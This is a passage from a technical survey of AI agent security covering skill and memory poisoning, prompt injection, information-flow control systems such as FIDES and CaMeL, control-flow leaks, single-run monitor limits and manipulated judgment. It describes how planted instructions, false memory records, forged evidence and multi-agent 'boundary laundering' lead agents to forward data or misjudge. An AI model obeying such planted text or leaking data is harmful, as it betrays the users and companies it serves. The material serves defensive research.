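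The audit also found that 88.5% of the skills contained only written instructions, with no scripts. In one code-review skill, hidden comments told the agent to approve any code marked "security-exempt". The agent carries out such an instruction itself, without any malicious program. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that nothing separates a skill's logic from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through the agent's logged-in accounts. Tool integrity covers such a skill in principle, but the defence has to constrain the agent as well as any scripts.

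### How a false record reaches a later task

Memory poisoning places a false or malicious record in an agent's memory so that it affects later tasks. Unlike training data poisoning, it doesn't change the model's weights. For example, an agent might store a false claim from a supplier's email that the employee wants a copy of every outgoing invoice sent to an outside address.

1. *Entry.* The office assistant reads the email while summarising the morning's mail. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four ways in which this can lead to a new record. The text may tell the agent to remember something. The developer's instructions may tell it to save anything relevant. The software may condense a long session into a summary, or the agent may turn a completed task into a reusable procedure.
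2. *Storage.* The memory system often rewrites what it saves. The record might become "User wants outgoing invoices copied to this address", with no mention of the email.
3. *Retrieval.* A week later, the employee asks the assistant to send an invoice to a customer. The software searches the memory for relevant notes and finds this one.
4. *Use.* The software puts the note into the context with her request. The model takes the note for her standing order and sends the copy. A false account number would work slightly differently, because the model would take it as a fact and use it in carrying out her real order.

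Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the cycle with two equations:

*c*ₜ = ρ(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Before session *t*, the retrieval function ρ uses the request *x*ₜ to select notes *c*ₜ from the memory *M*ₜ₋₁. After the session, the update function *U* combines that memory with τₜ, everything that happened in the session, to produce *M*ₜ. The supplier's text can enter memory through τₜ because it was part of a tool's result. It can then be among the notes retrieved in any later session, even if the supplier never writes again.

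*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, a 2025 paper, describes MINJA, an attack in which a user plants malicious records in an agent's memory just by asking the agent questions. The records then mislead the agent when it serves other people.

### Microsoft's email assistant

Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, published in April 2025, includes a test of memory poisoning on an email assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and had tools for reading and writing its own memory. For each email it could reply, ignore the message or notify the user.

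The first email the agent received contained a malicious instruction. A colleague named Alice appeared to ask a routine question about technical documentation, but in the middle she asked the recipient to remember a new procedure. After answering any future email about the company's code, he should "quietly forward" the response to an outside address. The testers then sent 30 ordinary emails, ten for each type of response, and the ten that called for replies were all about internal code.

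The attack succeeded in 4 of 10 cases. In the other 6, the assistant replied without checking its memory. When the testers changed the system prompt to tell the assistant to search its memory before answering any email, the attack's success rate rose to over 80%. The assistant handled unrelated emails correctly, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

The first result comes from only ten relevant emails, so it is consistent with a true rate from about 12% to 74%, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The explanation for the failures is more informative than the percentages. An instruction that any developer might add to make an assistant more helpful also made the attack work better. Dash and colleagues found the same tendency in two other agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, which were easier to exploit when they wrote and retrieved memories more aggressively.

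Microsoft's suggested remedies include requiring outside authentication or validation for every memory update. This would have stopped Alice's instruction if the user had been asked to approve it and had read it carefully. But having to approve every note would soon become tiresome, and people might start approving notes without reading them.

### Measuring poisoned memory

Yang and colleagues, some of whom work at Microsoft, built a more systematic test by joining tasks from AgentDojo into 155 sequences of sessions. Of these, 93 stayed within one area, such as banking or travel, and 31 mixed several areas. The other 31 also mixed areas but began with a history of harmless conversations, averaging about 48 sessions, to test whether the added memories would make the poison less effective.

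The attacker's text appeared only once in each sequence, at the end of one tool result. Every later session started with a fresh context, so the text could affect the agent only through memory. Yang and colleagues recorded whether the agent carried out the attacker's objective in any later session, and the share of later sessions in which it did. For example, if the objective was to forward an invoice and the agent did so in two of ten later sessions, the attack would count as successful on the first measure and score 20% on the second.

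All five memory systems tested were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. When a language model repeatedly rewrote the attacker's text using feedback from practice runs, attack success increased by roughly 2% to 31%, so a memory system's result against a fixed attack may overstate its safety.

Dash and colleagues measured the stages separately. On average, 50.46% of their attacks got the intended content into memory, and 41.05% of those succeeded at the later stage. Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate that one attack in five succeeded from start to finish.

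How a system stores memories also affects its vulnerability to poisoning. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that systems keeping whole passages were the most vulnerable, because the attacker's text survived intact. Systems that broke text into separate facts were comparatively robust. The models completed 91% to 97% of tasks correctly without poisoned memory, but a poisoned memory shifted 55% to 67% of their responses toward the attacker's target. Ordinary competence tests would therefore not reveal the weakness.

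### A false record that the agent was allowed to write

Suppose a fraudster posing as the supplier emails to say that the supplier has moved banks, and gives a new account number. The email contains no instruction, but the developer has told the assistant to note useful facts about suppliers, so it stores "Supplier's account: 4471". The next week, the employee asks the assistant to pay an invoice from the supplier, and the money goes to the fraudster.

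Dash and colleagues call this kind of attack policy-conformant fact injection. A filter that looks for commands finds none, and the injected claim is plausible because real suppliers do change banks. Nobody wrote to the memory without permission, so storage integrity held, if that means only that authorised software writes the records and nobody alters them afterwards.

But the assistant could have stored "An email on 3 March said that the supplier's account is now 4471," which would be true even though the email was a lie. The shorter record makes a stranger's claim look like something the assistant knows. The statutory definition of integrity includes authenticity, which requires information to come from its apparent source. The shorter record fails that test, so the assistant broke the record's integrity when writing it, even though the storage worked perfectly.

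The longer record is accurate, and the failure comes later, in treating an unverified email as sufficient grounds for a payment. The same record would be adequate if the employee asked which suppliers had mentioned changing banks. How much to trust the record depends on its use, which the assistant can't know when it saves the note.

Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) recommends that software establish where information came from before storing it, and treat retrieval as a "risk decision", since a record that was safe to store can become misleading. For example, a supplier's account number might be correct in March and out of date by July, without any attack. For payments, a rule like Santos-Grueiro's would be safer than trusting the assistant's judgment. Under that rule, the remembered number could fill the payee field only after trusted code had checked it against the company's supplier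 register.

Recording where a memory came from doesn't always help. Microsoft's security researchers found 50 prompts from 31 companies designed to make AI assistants remember those companies as trusted sources or otherwise favour them. The companies hid the prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in, so an assistant that recorded the source might attribute the prompt to the user, who had never read it.

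A false record can also produce others. After paying the fraudster, the assistant might save a note that it had paid the supplier at account 4471. Yang and colleagues call this spread *propagation*, distinct from the *persistence* of the original record. Deleting the first note would leave the second in place, and the second note's source label would correctly name the assistant. To reveal the problem, the label would also have to show that the account number came from the email.

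## Formal models of information flow in agents

A label on the supplier's account number can prevent a fraudulent payment only if it stays attached each time the assistant rewrites the note and software checks it before the money is sent. Information-flow control is meant to attach labels to data, carry them over whenever a program copies or combines the data, and block operations that the labels don't allow.

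Under this approach, confidentiality and integrity both restrict the flow of information. Confidentiality limits where information may go, so the salaries may not reach the supplier. Integrity limits what may influence an action, so the supplier's email may not influence a payment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing the causes of agents' actions, describes the aim as preventing untrusted data from gaining unauthorised influence over tool calls, memory updates and other changes.

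### Rules for secrecy and trust

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote the best-known secrecy rules in the early 1970s for military computers that held files at several levels of classification. A few years later, Kenneth Biba reversed the rules to protect integrity.

| Model | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Bell–LaPadula (secrecy) | A program may not read anything more secret than its own level | It may not write to anything less secret |
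| Biba (integrity) | A program may not read anything less trusted than its own level | It may not write to anything more trusted |

The rule against writing secret data to public files exists because programs can be untrustworthy. Someone cleared for secrets might run a program whose hidden code copies a secret file into a public one. The rule blocks the copy even if nobody has found the hidden code. An agent that has read a malicious email poses much the same problem.

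Biba's strict rules would stop a trusted assistant from reading the supplier's email. He also described a less strict low-water-mark policy, in which a program may read untrusted data, but its trust level then drops to that of the data. An agent's context can follow the same rule, becoming less trusted as soon as untrusted text enters it.

In 1976, Dorothy Denning generalised such schemes with a lattice, which is a set of labels ordered by how restrictive they are, with a rule for combining any two. Data may flow only to the same label or a more restrictive one. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Two labels can differ without either being more restrictive than the other, so a lattice can also represent groups of people.

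### Labelling the payroll file and the supplier's email

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) applies such a lattice to agents. In its simplest form, each label combines a trust level, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), with a secrecy level, public (L) or secret (H). Untrusted and secret are the more restrictive levels. Combined data takes the more restrictive level of each kind, so it is untrusted if any part is untrusted and secret if any part is secret.

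For the office assistant, the employee's request is (T, L), the payroll file (T, H) and the supplier's email (U, L). Once the assistant has read both the file and the email, its context has the label

(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H),

where ⊔ means "combined with". Costa and colleagues give two rules to check before a tool call:

- *Consequential actions:* the call may proceed only if its label is trusted.
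- *Sending data:* the call may proceed only if everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it.

Suppose that sending email counts as a consequential action, that the finance director may read secrets and that the supplier may not. The rules then give these results:

| What the assistant has read besides the request | Label of its context | May it email the director? | May it email the supplier? |
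|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (T, L) | Yes | Yes |
| The supplier's email | (U, L) | No | No |
| The payroll file | (T, H) | Yes | No |
| Both | (U, H) | No | No |

The injected order to send the payroll file now violates both rules, however persuasive the email is. But once the assistant has read the supplier's email, it also can't send him a thank-you note.

The third row also blocks Monday's legitimate transfer of the payroll file to the supplier, who is acting as payroll contractor. Two secrecy levels can't distinguish permitted recipients from other outsiders, so Costa and colleagues also describe labels that list the permitted readers. If the payroll file's label lists the contractor, Monday's email satisfies both rules. If an email from the contractor prompts the transfer, the first rule blocks it because the call is untrusted, even though he is a permitted reader. Data isolation alone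 would allow it.

Lists of readers combine by intersection. If the employee and the director may read the payroll total, and the employee and the supplier may read an invoice number, a message containing both may go only to the employee. Lists of possible writers, which measure trust, combine by union, because anyone who could have altered either piece could have affected the result.

### Noninterference

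Labels are a means of enforcing a policy, and a separate definition says what the policy is supposed to achieve. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982. Write *s* for a system's secret inputs, *p* for its other inputs and Out(*p*, *s*) for everything an outsider can observe. Confidentiality requires

Out(*p*, *s*) = Out(*p*, *s*′) for all *p*, *s* and *s*′.

If somebody changes the salaries and nothing else, the supplier must see exactly the same behaviour. For integrity, write *t* for the trusted inputs, *u* for the untrusted ones and Act(*t*, *u*) for the consequential actions. The requirement is

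Act(*t*, *u*) = Act(*t*, *u*′) for all *t*, *u* and *u*′.

If somebody replaces the supplier's email with another, the assistant must still take the same consequential actions. Its summary may change, because the employee asked what the email contained. A language model's output is partly random, so for agents both conditions must compare probabilities.

Noninterference can't be confirmed by watching one run. Suppose the assistant reads the payroll file and then sends the supplier a note reading "Thanks, received." The supplier learns nothing about the salaries if the assistant would have sent the note whatever they were, but learns something about the payroll total if the assistant sends such notes only when the total is below a million dollars. The log could be identical in both cases, because they differ only in what the assistant would have done with another payroll file.

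*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why she is busy. If the slots it offers depend on whether a busy block is a confidential interview, it leaks the reason, even though every slot it offers is free. The paper proves that a monitor that watches single runs and never raises a false alarm detects none of these violations. The security condition requires two runs that differ only in the secret to agree, and any single run agrees with itself, so flagging it would be a false alarm. When nine language models judged the actions one at a time, they approved nearly all of them. The same models flagged the problem when they saw both runs.

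Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues made the general point about software earlier, in *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018), and developed algorithms that monitor several runs together. Comparing runs helps less when agents behave randomly. Pandey and colleagues show that it then yields only statistical evidence, since two outputs may differ by chance rather than because of the secret.

A system that labels data avoids the comparison by checking a stricter condition in a single run, for example that no secret value reaches an outsider. Because the condition is stricter, the check produces false alarms. If the labels track only the contents of messages, it also misses the thank-you note, which contains no salary data.

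### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built the label rules into a system called FIDES. It adapts a design by the programmer Simon Willison that uses two language models, only one of which reads untrusted text.

1. *Labelling.* Each tool's results arrive with labels. The supplier's email is untrusted, while the employee's request and the developer's instructions count as trusted and public.
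2. *Hiding.* If a result has a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The context keeps its old label.
3. *Reading in quarantine.* To summarise the email, the planning model calls a second model, which has no tools. The summary goes into a new variable that inherits the email's label.
4. *Using or opening variables.* The planning model can put a variable's name into a tool call, and the software fills in the contents. It can also open the variable and read it, but the context then takes on the variable's label.
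5. *Checking.* Before every tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with the rules and blocks the call if it fails.

The assistant can now do some of the tasks that the simple table ruled out. If the employee asks it to summarise the supplier's mail and send the summary to the director, her request determines the tool and the recipient, so both are trusted. Only the message body is untrusted, and the policy can allow that. The supplier can still distort the summary, but he can't make the assistant open the payroll file or change the recipient.

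Some tasks require the planning model to receive information from the mail, such as whether anyone has asked for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, and a policy may let the planning model act on that answer because a single bit leaves little room for an injected instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their own count, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without label rules, and none succeeded against FIDES with rules. The benchmark's automatic scoring reported three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected such discrepancies and rejected them, in some cases because the policy permitted the action. Their count of zero therefore means that no attack broke the written policy.

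The basic agent also had no real successes against it once the rules were on. The rules themselves provide the security, and what the hiding of data adds is completed tasks:

| AgentDojo environment | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
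| Simple average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

These figures are for runs without attacks. FIDES recovers about 8 of the 42 points that the basic agent loses under the rules. It does worse on travel, where the rules let many tools run after the agent has read untrusted text, so hiding that text helps little, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose to 68%, and its average lead over the basic agent rose to 16 points. The introduction to Costa and colleagues' paper says that hiding data, without any rules, lowers performance by 6.3%. The paper's results show a drop of 23.7 points for GPT-4o, so the 6.3% figure presumably comes from o1. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably lose less.

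### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, writes the whole plan before reading any untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
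3. Where the plan needs something from untrusted text, such as an invoice number, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model without tools.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers, and carries the tags into anything that the program computes from it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies it.

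An instruction in the supplier's email can change a variable's value, but it can't add a step to the program. If the plan already contains branches, the instruction can influence which one the program takes. The policies in step 5 cover the remaining danger that the program makes the planned call with data the attacker chose, such as a payment to the attacker's account.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and compared it with Randori, an agent of their own. The results with GPT-5.2 were:

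| System | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Randori, rules on | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |

The policies seem to add almost no security despite having major drawbacks, but the benchmark partly explains this. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of its 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan for that task, so planning first blocks it without any policy. An attacker who studied the system would choose an attack from the other 47 pairings.

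Randori's advantage is also uncertain. The 48 runs are three repetitions of 16 tasks, so the margins of error exceed 18 points. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. It rehearses each plan in a simulated environment before running it, and its planning model may decide in advance to trust particular outside data. Both successful attacks exploited that trust. The user asked the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

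Randori runs on a small programming language whose rules satisfy a form of noninterference. Garby and colleagues proved this in Lean, a proof checker. The proof covers agents that write and run their own code, but it does not account for what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. FIDES has formal guarantees for its own type of agent loop, and CaMeL has no comparable proof.

Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT extends CaMeL by checking the entire plan before any tool runs. A company might require approval before the assistant makes a payment, and CaMeL would detect a missing approval only at the payment step, after the earlier steps have run. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a diagram of its possible states and searches for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it sends a description of the path to the planning model, which can repair the plan. CaMeLoT can't determine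 in advance how many times a loop will run, so it allows for every possibility and may reject some safe plans. Its rules use a standard temporal logic. Finkbeiner and colleagues say this type of logic can't express noninterference, so CaMeLoT also checks labels.

### Guarantees for the model or for the system

Training a model to resist injected instructions gives only a probabilistic barrier. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, contrast such training and input filters with system-level defences, which enforce rules outside the model. A rule about where salary data may go concerns the mail server and its recipients, so it seems more natural to state the property for the whole system. The system can then keep the property even when the model fails. In Garby and colleagues' design, if a plan makes no exceptions to the label rules, even a fully compromised model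 can do only what the trusted tool library permits. *APPA* (2026), another labelling system, makes no assumption about whether a bad call comes from an injection, a hallucination, poor reasoning or some other cause.

Protecting each agent separately isn't enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent gives orders to a database agent and a messaging agent, all three protected by CaMeL. The user asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an attacker's instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent correctly treated the text as untrusted data, but then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

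They call this "boundary laundering", and fix it by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The benchmark attacks rarely exploited this gap, but the constructed example shows that an attacker can. The tests ran without data policies, so they measured only whether attackers could change which tools the agents called.

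The choice of model still matters. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that stronger models lost less usefulness under the new protocol. Label rules also could not have identified the payment instructions in the replaced file as suspicious. Using labels alone, Randori could only have refused to act on any such file, as it does when it is not allowed to make exceptions.

### Labels that spread

If an agent's context takes on the restrictions of everything the agent reads, soon nobody may act on that context or share it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion". For example, if the office assistant had read some emails and the payroll file, its context would stay untrusted and secret even when its next task involved neither.

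Hiding data in variables slows the spread of labels. Costa and colleagues also mention a method that works out which messages influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone, so that the response needs only their labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source. This could preserve much of an agent's usefulness, but the guarantee would be weaker because an attacker would look for cases where the estimates are wrong.

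Most systems also need deliberate exceptions. Declassification lowers the secrecy of data, for example when the employer approves publishing the total payroll but not individual salaries. Endorsement raises the trust placed in data, for example when the assistant accepts an invoice number from an email after checking it against the order.

One approach limits how much information an exception can carry. Garby and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts an email into one of a fixed set of categories and uses the category as the subject of its reply. If there are *n* categories, the attacker controls at most log₂ *n* bits, or three bits for eight categories. This makes it hard to insert an instruction, but it doesn't limit the harm, because one bit can be enough to get the supplier's invoice approved.

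Another approach controls who can make an exception. Costa and colleagues point out that enforcing only the rule for consequential actions gives a form of "robust declassification", in which secrets can leave only when nothing untrusted influenced the decision. The employee could then order the payroll file sent anywhere, but an injected email could not trigger a transfer. This works for Monday's transfer but doesn't protect the company from her mistakes. *SafeFlow* (2026), a system for groups of agents, lets a language model point to evidence for releasing data but not authorise the release. *Agent libOS* (2026) makes each approval to release data valid for one use, with a fixed sender, destination and content, much as Santos-Grueiro's gate does for permissions to call a tool.

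An exception to integrity need not weaken confidentiality. Garby and colleagues prove that in their language, endorsing untrusted data never leaks secrets, whatever the attacker writes. The attacker may gain influence over an action, but the secrecy labels still apply.

### Leaks through control flow

A program can reveal a secret through its choices without copying the secret anywhere. Garby and colleagues adapt an example from the 1970s to show that CaMeL's tags miss some of these leaks. In a version of it, a plan starts with two public variables, *check* and *rich*, both set to true:

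1. If the customer's balance is above a threshold, set *check* to false.
2. If *check* is still true, set *rich* to false.
3. If *rich* is still true, send an email to an outsider.

When the balance is high, step 1 changes *check*, and CaMeL marks it as secret. Step 2 then does nothing, so *rich* remains true and public, and the email goes out. When the balance is low, step 2 sets *rich* to false and no email goes out. The outsider learns whether the customer is rich, although *rich* was never marked as secret. CaMeL marks a variable when the program changes it, but here leaving *rich* unchanged reveals the information.

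An attacker would have trouble exploiting this gap, because CaMeL writes the plan before reading anything the attacker controls. But the gap means that CaMeL's tags don't guarantee noninterference. Garby and colleagues found a second gap, in the loop that reruns a plan after an error. That loop is outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels, so repeated attempts could reveal a secret one bit at a time.

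FIDES deliberately allows such leaks. Its rule for sending data checks the secrecy of a message's contents, not of whatever led the model to send it. After reading the payroll file, the assistant could reveal whether the total exceeded a million dollars by sending the supplier a public price list only if it did. Costa and colleagues aim for "explicit secrecy", which covers direct flows of data but not what an observer infers from the agent's choice of actions. They consider the stronger property, noninterference, too restrictive because it would let the assistant do almost nothing visible to outsiders after reading a secret. Their choice seems sensible for most offices, since copying out the whole payroll file does far more damage than revealing one fact about it. It is less suitable where a single fact is the secret, such as whether a company is about to be sold.

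### Writing the policies

All these guarantees depend on labels and rules that people have to write. When Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, they marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company doesn't have a list of the attacks it will face. It would have to decide, for example, whether to trust a calendar invitation from a colleague whose account might have been stolen.

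To apply noninterference to the scheduling assistant, Pandey and colleagues similarly have to specify which facts about the calendar the assistant may use and which features of its replies count as disclosures. They acknowledge that this can take substantial human judgment in realistic work.

*APPA* lets developers label tools gradually by accepting unlabelled ones. It records these as unresolved sources alongside the known labels, and passes a check only if the known labels are enough to justify doing so. A company could label its payroll and mail tools first and the rest later. In the meantime, many actions may still be blocked for an agent that depends on unlabelled tools.

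### One definition for three properties

FIDES and CaMeL have separate rules for secrecy and trust, and neither set requires the agent to be useful. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) combines confidentiality, integrity and availability in one definition. It borrows the security game from cryptography, where a system is secure if no attacker with stated abilities has more than a small probability of winning.

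A predicate φ(prompt, context, result) is true when a result is acceptable for that prompt and context. Without interference from an attacker, the system must produce acceptable results with probability at least *p*, which Villa and colleagues call completeness. The security game then has four steps:

1. The system learns from its training data. Depending on the abilities granted to him, the attacker may alter the data or see the model.
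2. The attacker chooses a prompt and, if allowed, the context.
3. The system produces a result.
4. The attacker wins if φ is false, unless he won trivially, for instance by training the model to say that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can.

His advantage is

Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − *p*).

If the assistant gives unacceptable results 5% of the time and an attacker can raise that rate to 30%, the attacker's advantage is 25 percentage points. The system is ε-secure if no efficient attacker has an advantage above ε.

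A leaked salary, an unauthorised payment and a failure to answer can all make φ false, so one game covers confidentiality, integrity and availability. This allows a single measure of security, but a defender can't use it to identify which property failed. The hardest part of the definition is φ itself, which Villa and colleagues say nobody can implement. φ resembles the oracles of Siu and colleagues in this respect, but it combines their five judgments into one.

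Some confidentiality problems can't be reduced to checking φ on a single prompt, context and result, although Villa and colleagues argue that all of them can. Such a check works for a salary in an email to the supplier. But the scheduling assistant leaks information even though each of its replies is acceptable on its own, so a predicate checked on one run could prevent the leak only by also rejecting harmless replies.

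The framework is more useful for building systems from parts. φ may combine several requirements, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Villa and colleagues consider a design where one model proposes a result and another accepts or rejects it. According to their proof sketch, if the two parts have completeness *p*₁ and *p*₂, the whole has completeness of at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1. Two parts that are each right 95% of the time would give a system that is right at least 90% of the time.

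### Keeping training data confidential

Villa and colleagues also claim that existing approaches to keeping training data confidential "fundamentally conflict with completeness". Their argument uses a strong definition of confidentiality. The attacker sees the finished model and knows all the training data except one record, which he knows is one of two candidates. Confidentiality holds if he can correctly guess which candidate the developer used with probability at most 1/2 + ε.

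Suppose a developer trains a classifier on *n* labelled pictures of cats and dogs, and it labels new pictures correctly with probability *p*.

1. Swap the label on one training picture. If this changed the model's behaviour much, the attacker could detect the swap. Confidentiality therefore means that the probability of a correct answer changes by at most 2ε.
2. Swap the other labels one at a time. After *n* swaps, the probability has changed by at most 2*n*ε.
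3. The model has now learned from data in which every cat is a "dog" and every dog a "cat". It learns this as well as it learned the original labels, so it gives the originally correct answer with probability only 1 − *p*.
4. The total change is *p* − (1 − *p*), which can't exceed 2*n*ε. Therefore *p* ≤ 1/2 + *n*ε.

Cryptographers usually want ε small enough that *n*ε is close to zero, in which case the classifier would do hardly better than a coin toss.

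The proof is valid, but the claim about existing approaches is too broad. The limit on *p* matters only if ε is below 1/(2*n*), since otherwise *p* can be as high as 1. Differential privacy with a parameter of 0.1, which is strict by current standards, lets the attacker guess correctly about 52.5% of the time, so ε is about 0.025. With 1,000 pictures, the limit on *p* is then 25.5, which rules out nothing. The proof shows that a model can't hide every training record as thoroughly as encryption hides a message, but not that differential privacy as used in practice makes a model useless.

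Villa and colleagues themselves consider it excessive to treat every training record as secret. They suggest handling confidential records differently during training, removing them beforehand, or making φ reject any result that reveals them. Each option requires the developer to identify the confidential records first, which they describe as another classification problem for an AI system to solve.

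## Manipulated judgment and goals the agent sets itself

An attacker can mislead an agent without giving it an order. Suppose a conference uses an agent to score submitted papers, and an author adds a sentence to his paper claiming that leading experts consider it the best in its field. The agent may then give the paper a higher score. An agent can also stray from its task when nobody has tried to mislead it. Neither case fits easily under integrity, because in the first the author only gave the agent something to read, and in the second there is no attacker.

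### A condition for sound judgment

Qu and colleagues define judgment integrity by comparing two versions of the same material. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted data the agent has to read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) its decision, such as a score or a ranking. Let δ be something an attacker adds to *d*. The addition is task-irrelevant if it doesn't change the answer that a correct reasoner would give. Judgment integrity requires

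*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*) for every task-irrelevant δ,

where ⊕ means "with this change applied".

In the conference example, *d* is the paper and δ is the sentence of praise. Suppose the agent gives the paper 6 out of 10 without the praise and 8 with it. The praise adds no proof or experiment, so a correct reasoner would give the same score both times. The agent has therefore violated judgment integrity. A convincing new experiment could have justified the higher score.

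An evasion attack on a classifier violates much the same condition, except that the output is a label instead of a review. Noninterference would be too strict here, because it would require the agent to give the same score whatever the paper contained.

A model's scores vary at random, so a 6 from one run and an 8 from another are weak evidence of a real difference. A tester would have to score each version many times and compare the results. Qu and colleagues report no such test, so their paper describes the attack but does not show how often it works or how much it changes a score.

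The condition also has to hold for every paper, not only the author's first draft. Otherwise he could add the praise together with one minor experiment, and because the combined change is relevant to the task, the equation would allow any increase in the score. If the condition also holds for the draft that already contains the experiment, adding the praise to that draft can't change the score.

An agent that gives every paper a 6 satisfies the equation, which tests only whether irrelevant material can sway a judgment, not whether the judgment is good. Qu and colleagues' definition in words is broader. It requires all the agent's decisions to follow from objectives aligned with the user's, and this agent fails that requirement because the conference wanted the papers assessed.

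### Why existing defences leave judgment exposed

A designer can protect the choice of tool calls by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes it, but this doesn't work for a review because the agent has to read the paper to judge it. CaMeL could fix the whole plan in advance, pass the paper to its quarantined model and get back an inflated score without making any unauthorised call. An information-flow label could mark the score as untrusted, and the conference could then require a person to approve each acceptance, but that person would still see the inflated score.

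Training has a similar limit. StruQ and SecAlign make models more resistant to injected instructions, but Qu and colleagues point out that neither method guarantees anything about judgments. A filter could delete the most blatant praise, but almost every abstract promotes its own paper a little.

Qu and colleagues anticipate the objection that judgment integrity is too vague to be useful, and reply that naming it exposes a gap that existing defences overlook. They also anticipate the objection that their properties are too strong, and reply that formal verification defines correctness for whole programs even though current techniques struggle to prove it beyond modest sizes. Both replies are reasonable if "task-irrelevant" has a definite meaning, which is harder to establish when the attacker supplies false evidence instead of praise.

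### A forged certificate

Suppose the finance employee asks her office assistant to order cable from a supplier with a fire-safety certificate. One supplier has no certificate and attaches a forged one to his offer. The assistant believes the certificate is real and orders from him. Whether this violates judgment integrity depends on what the correct reasoner is supposed to judge.

Suppose he judges by the actual state of the world. The supplier is uncertified with or without the forgery, so the forgery is task-irrelevant and the assistant has failed, which seems right. But a *genuine* certificate doesn't change the world either, since the supplier was certified before attaching it. The genuine certificate is therefore task-irrelevant too, and the assistant must make the same decision whether or not it sees one. Only an agent that already knew whether the supplier was certified could do this.

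Now suppose the correct reasoner judges the documents. A careful reader with no other evidence would conclude that the supplier has a certificate. The forgery changes the right answer, so it is relevant, and the equation doesn't apply. The assistant therefore keeps its judgment integrity even though it buys unsafe cable.

Qu and colleagues' wording supports both interpretations. They refer to the "ground-truth answer", which suggests judging the decision against the world, but they also require the decision to depend only on the relevant content of the data, which suggests judging it against the documents. In their example of a paper review, the two interpretations mostly agree, because a paper's technical contribution is mostly on the page. They differ if the paper's author invented the experimental results. Even the sentence of praise is a borderline case, because it is a claim about what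 experts think, and a reviewer might reasonably give it some weight if it were true.

A more workable interpretation is that the correct reasoner makes the checks a competent buyer would make, such as looking up the certificate number in the issuer's register. A forgery that the register would expose is then task-irrelevant, while a genuine certificate still counts as evidence. Some forgeries would still pass, but they would also fool a competent human buyer. But somebody has to decide which checks each task requires, so judgment integrity, like the guarantees for tool calls, would depend on a written policy.

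### Are the four properties enough?

Qu and colleagues argue that their four properties are jointly sufficient because judgment integrity protects the agent's reasoning and the other three protect its tool calls. They assume that every threat comes from untrusted data or untrusted tools, and that an attacker can corrupt the reasoning only by using untrusted data to distort a decision.

The part of the argument about reasoning does not account for false evidence, such as the forged certificate, if the correct reasoner judges only the documents. By that standard, the assistant's judgment was sound. Instruction integrity holds because the employee asked for the order. The supplier received only the details he needed, and the ordering tool worked as described. All four properties hold, yet the company has bought the cable that the employee's request was meant to rule out.

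If the correct reasoner judges by the actual state of the world, the forgery violates judgment integrity and the argument holds, but it depends on a condition that no real agent can meet. If the reasoner instead judges by specified checks, the result is weaker, and the four properties protect only against false evidence that those checks would expose.

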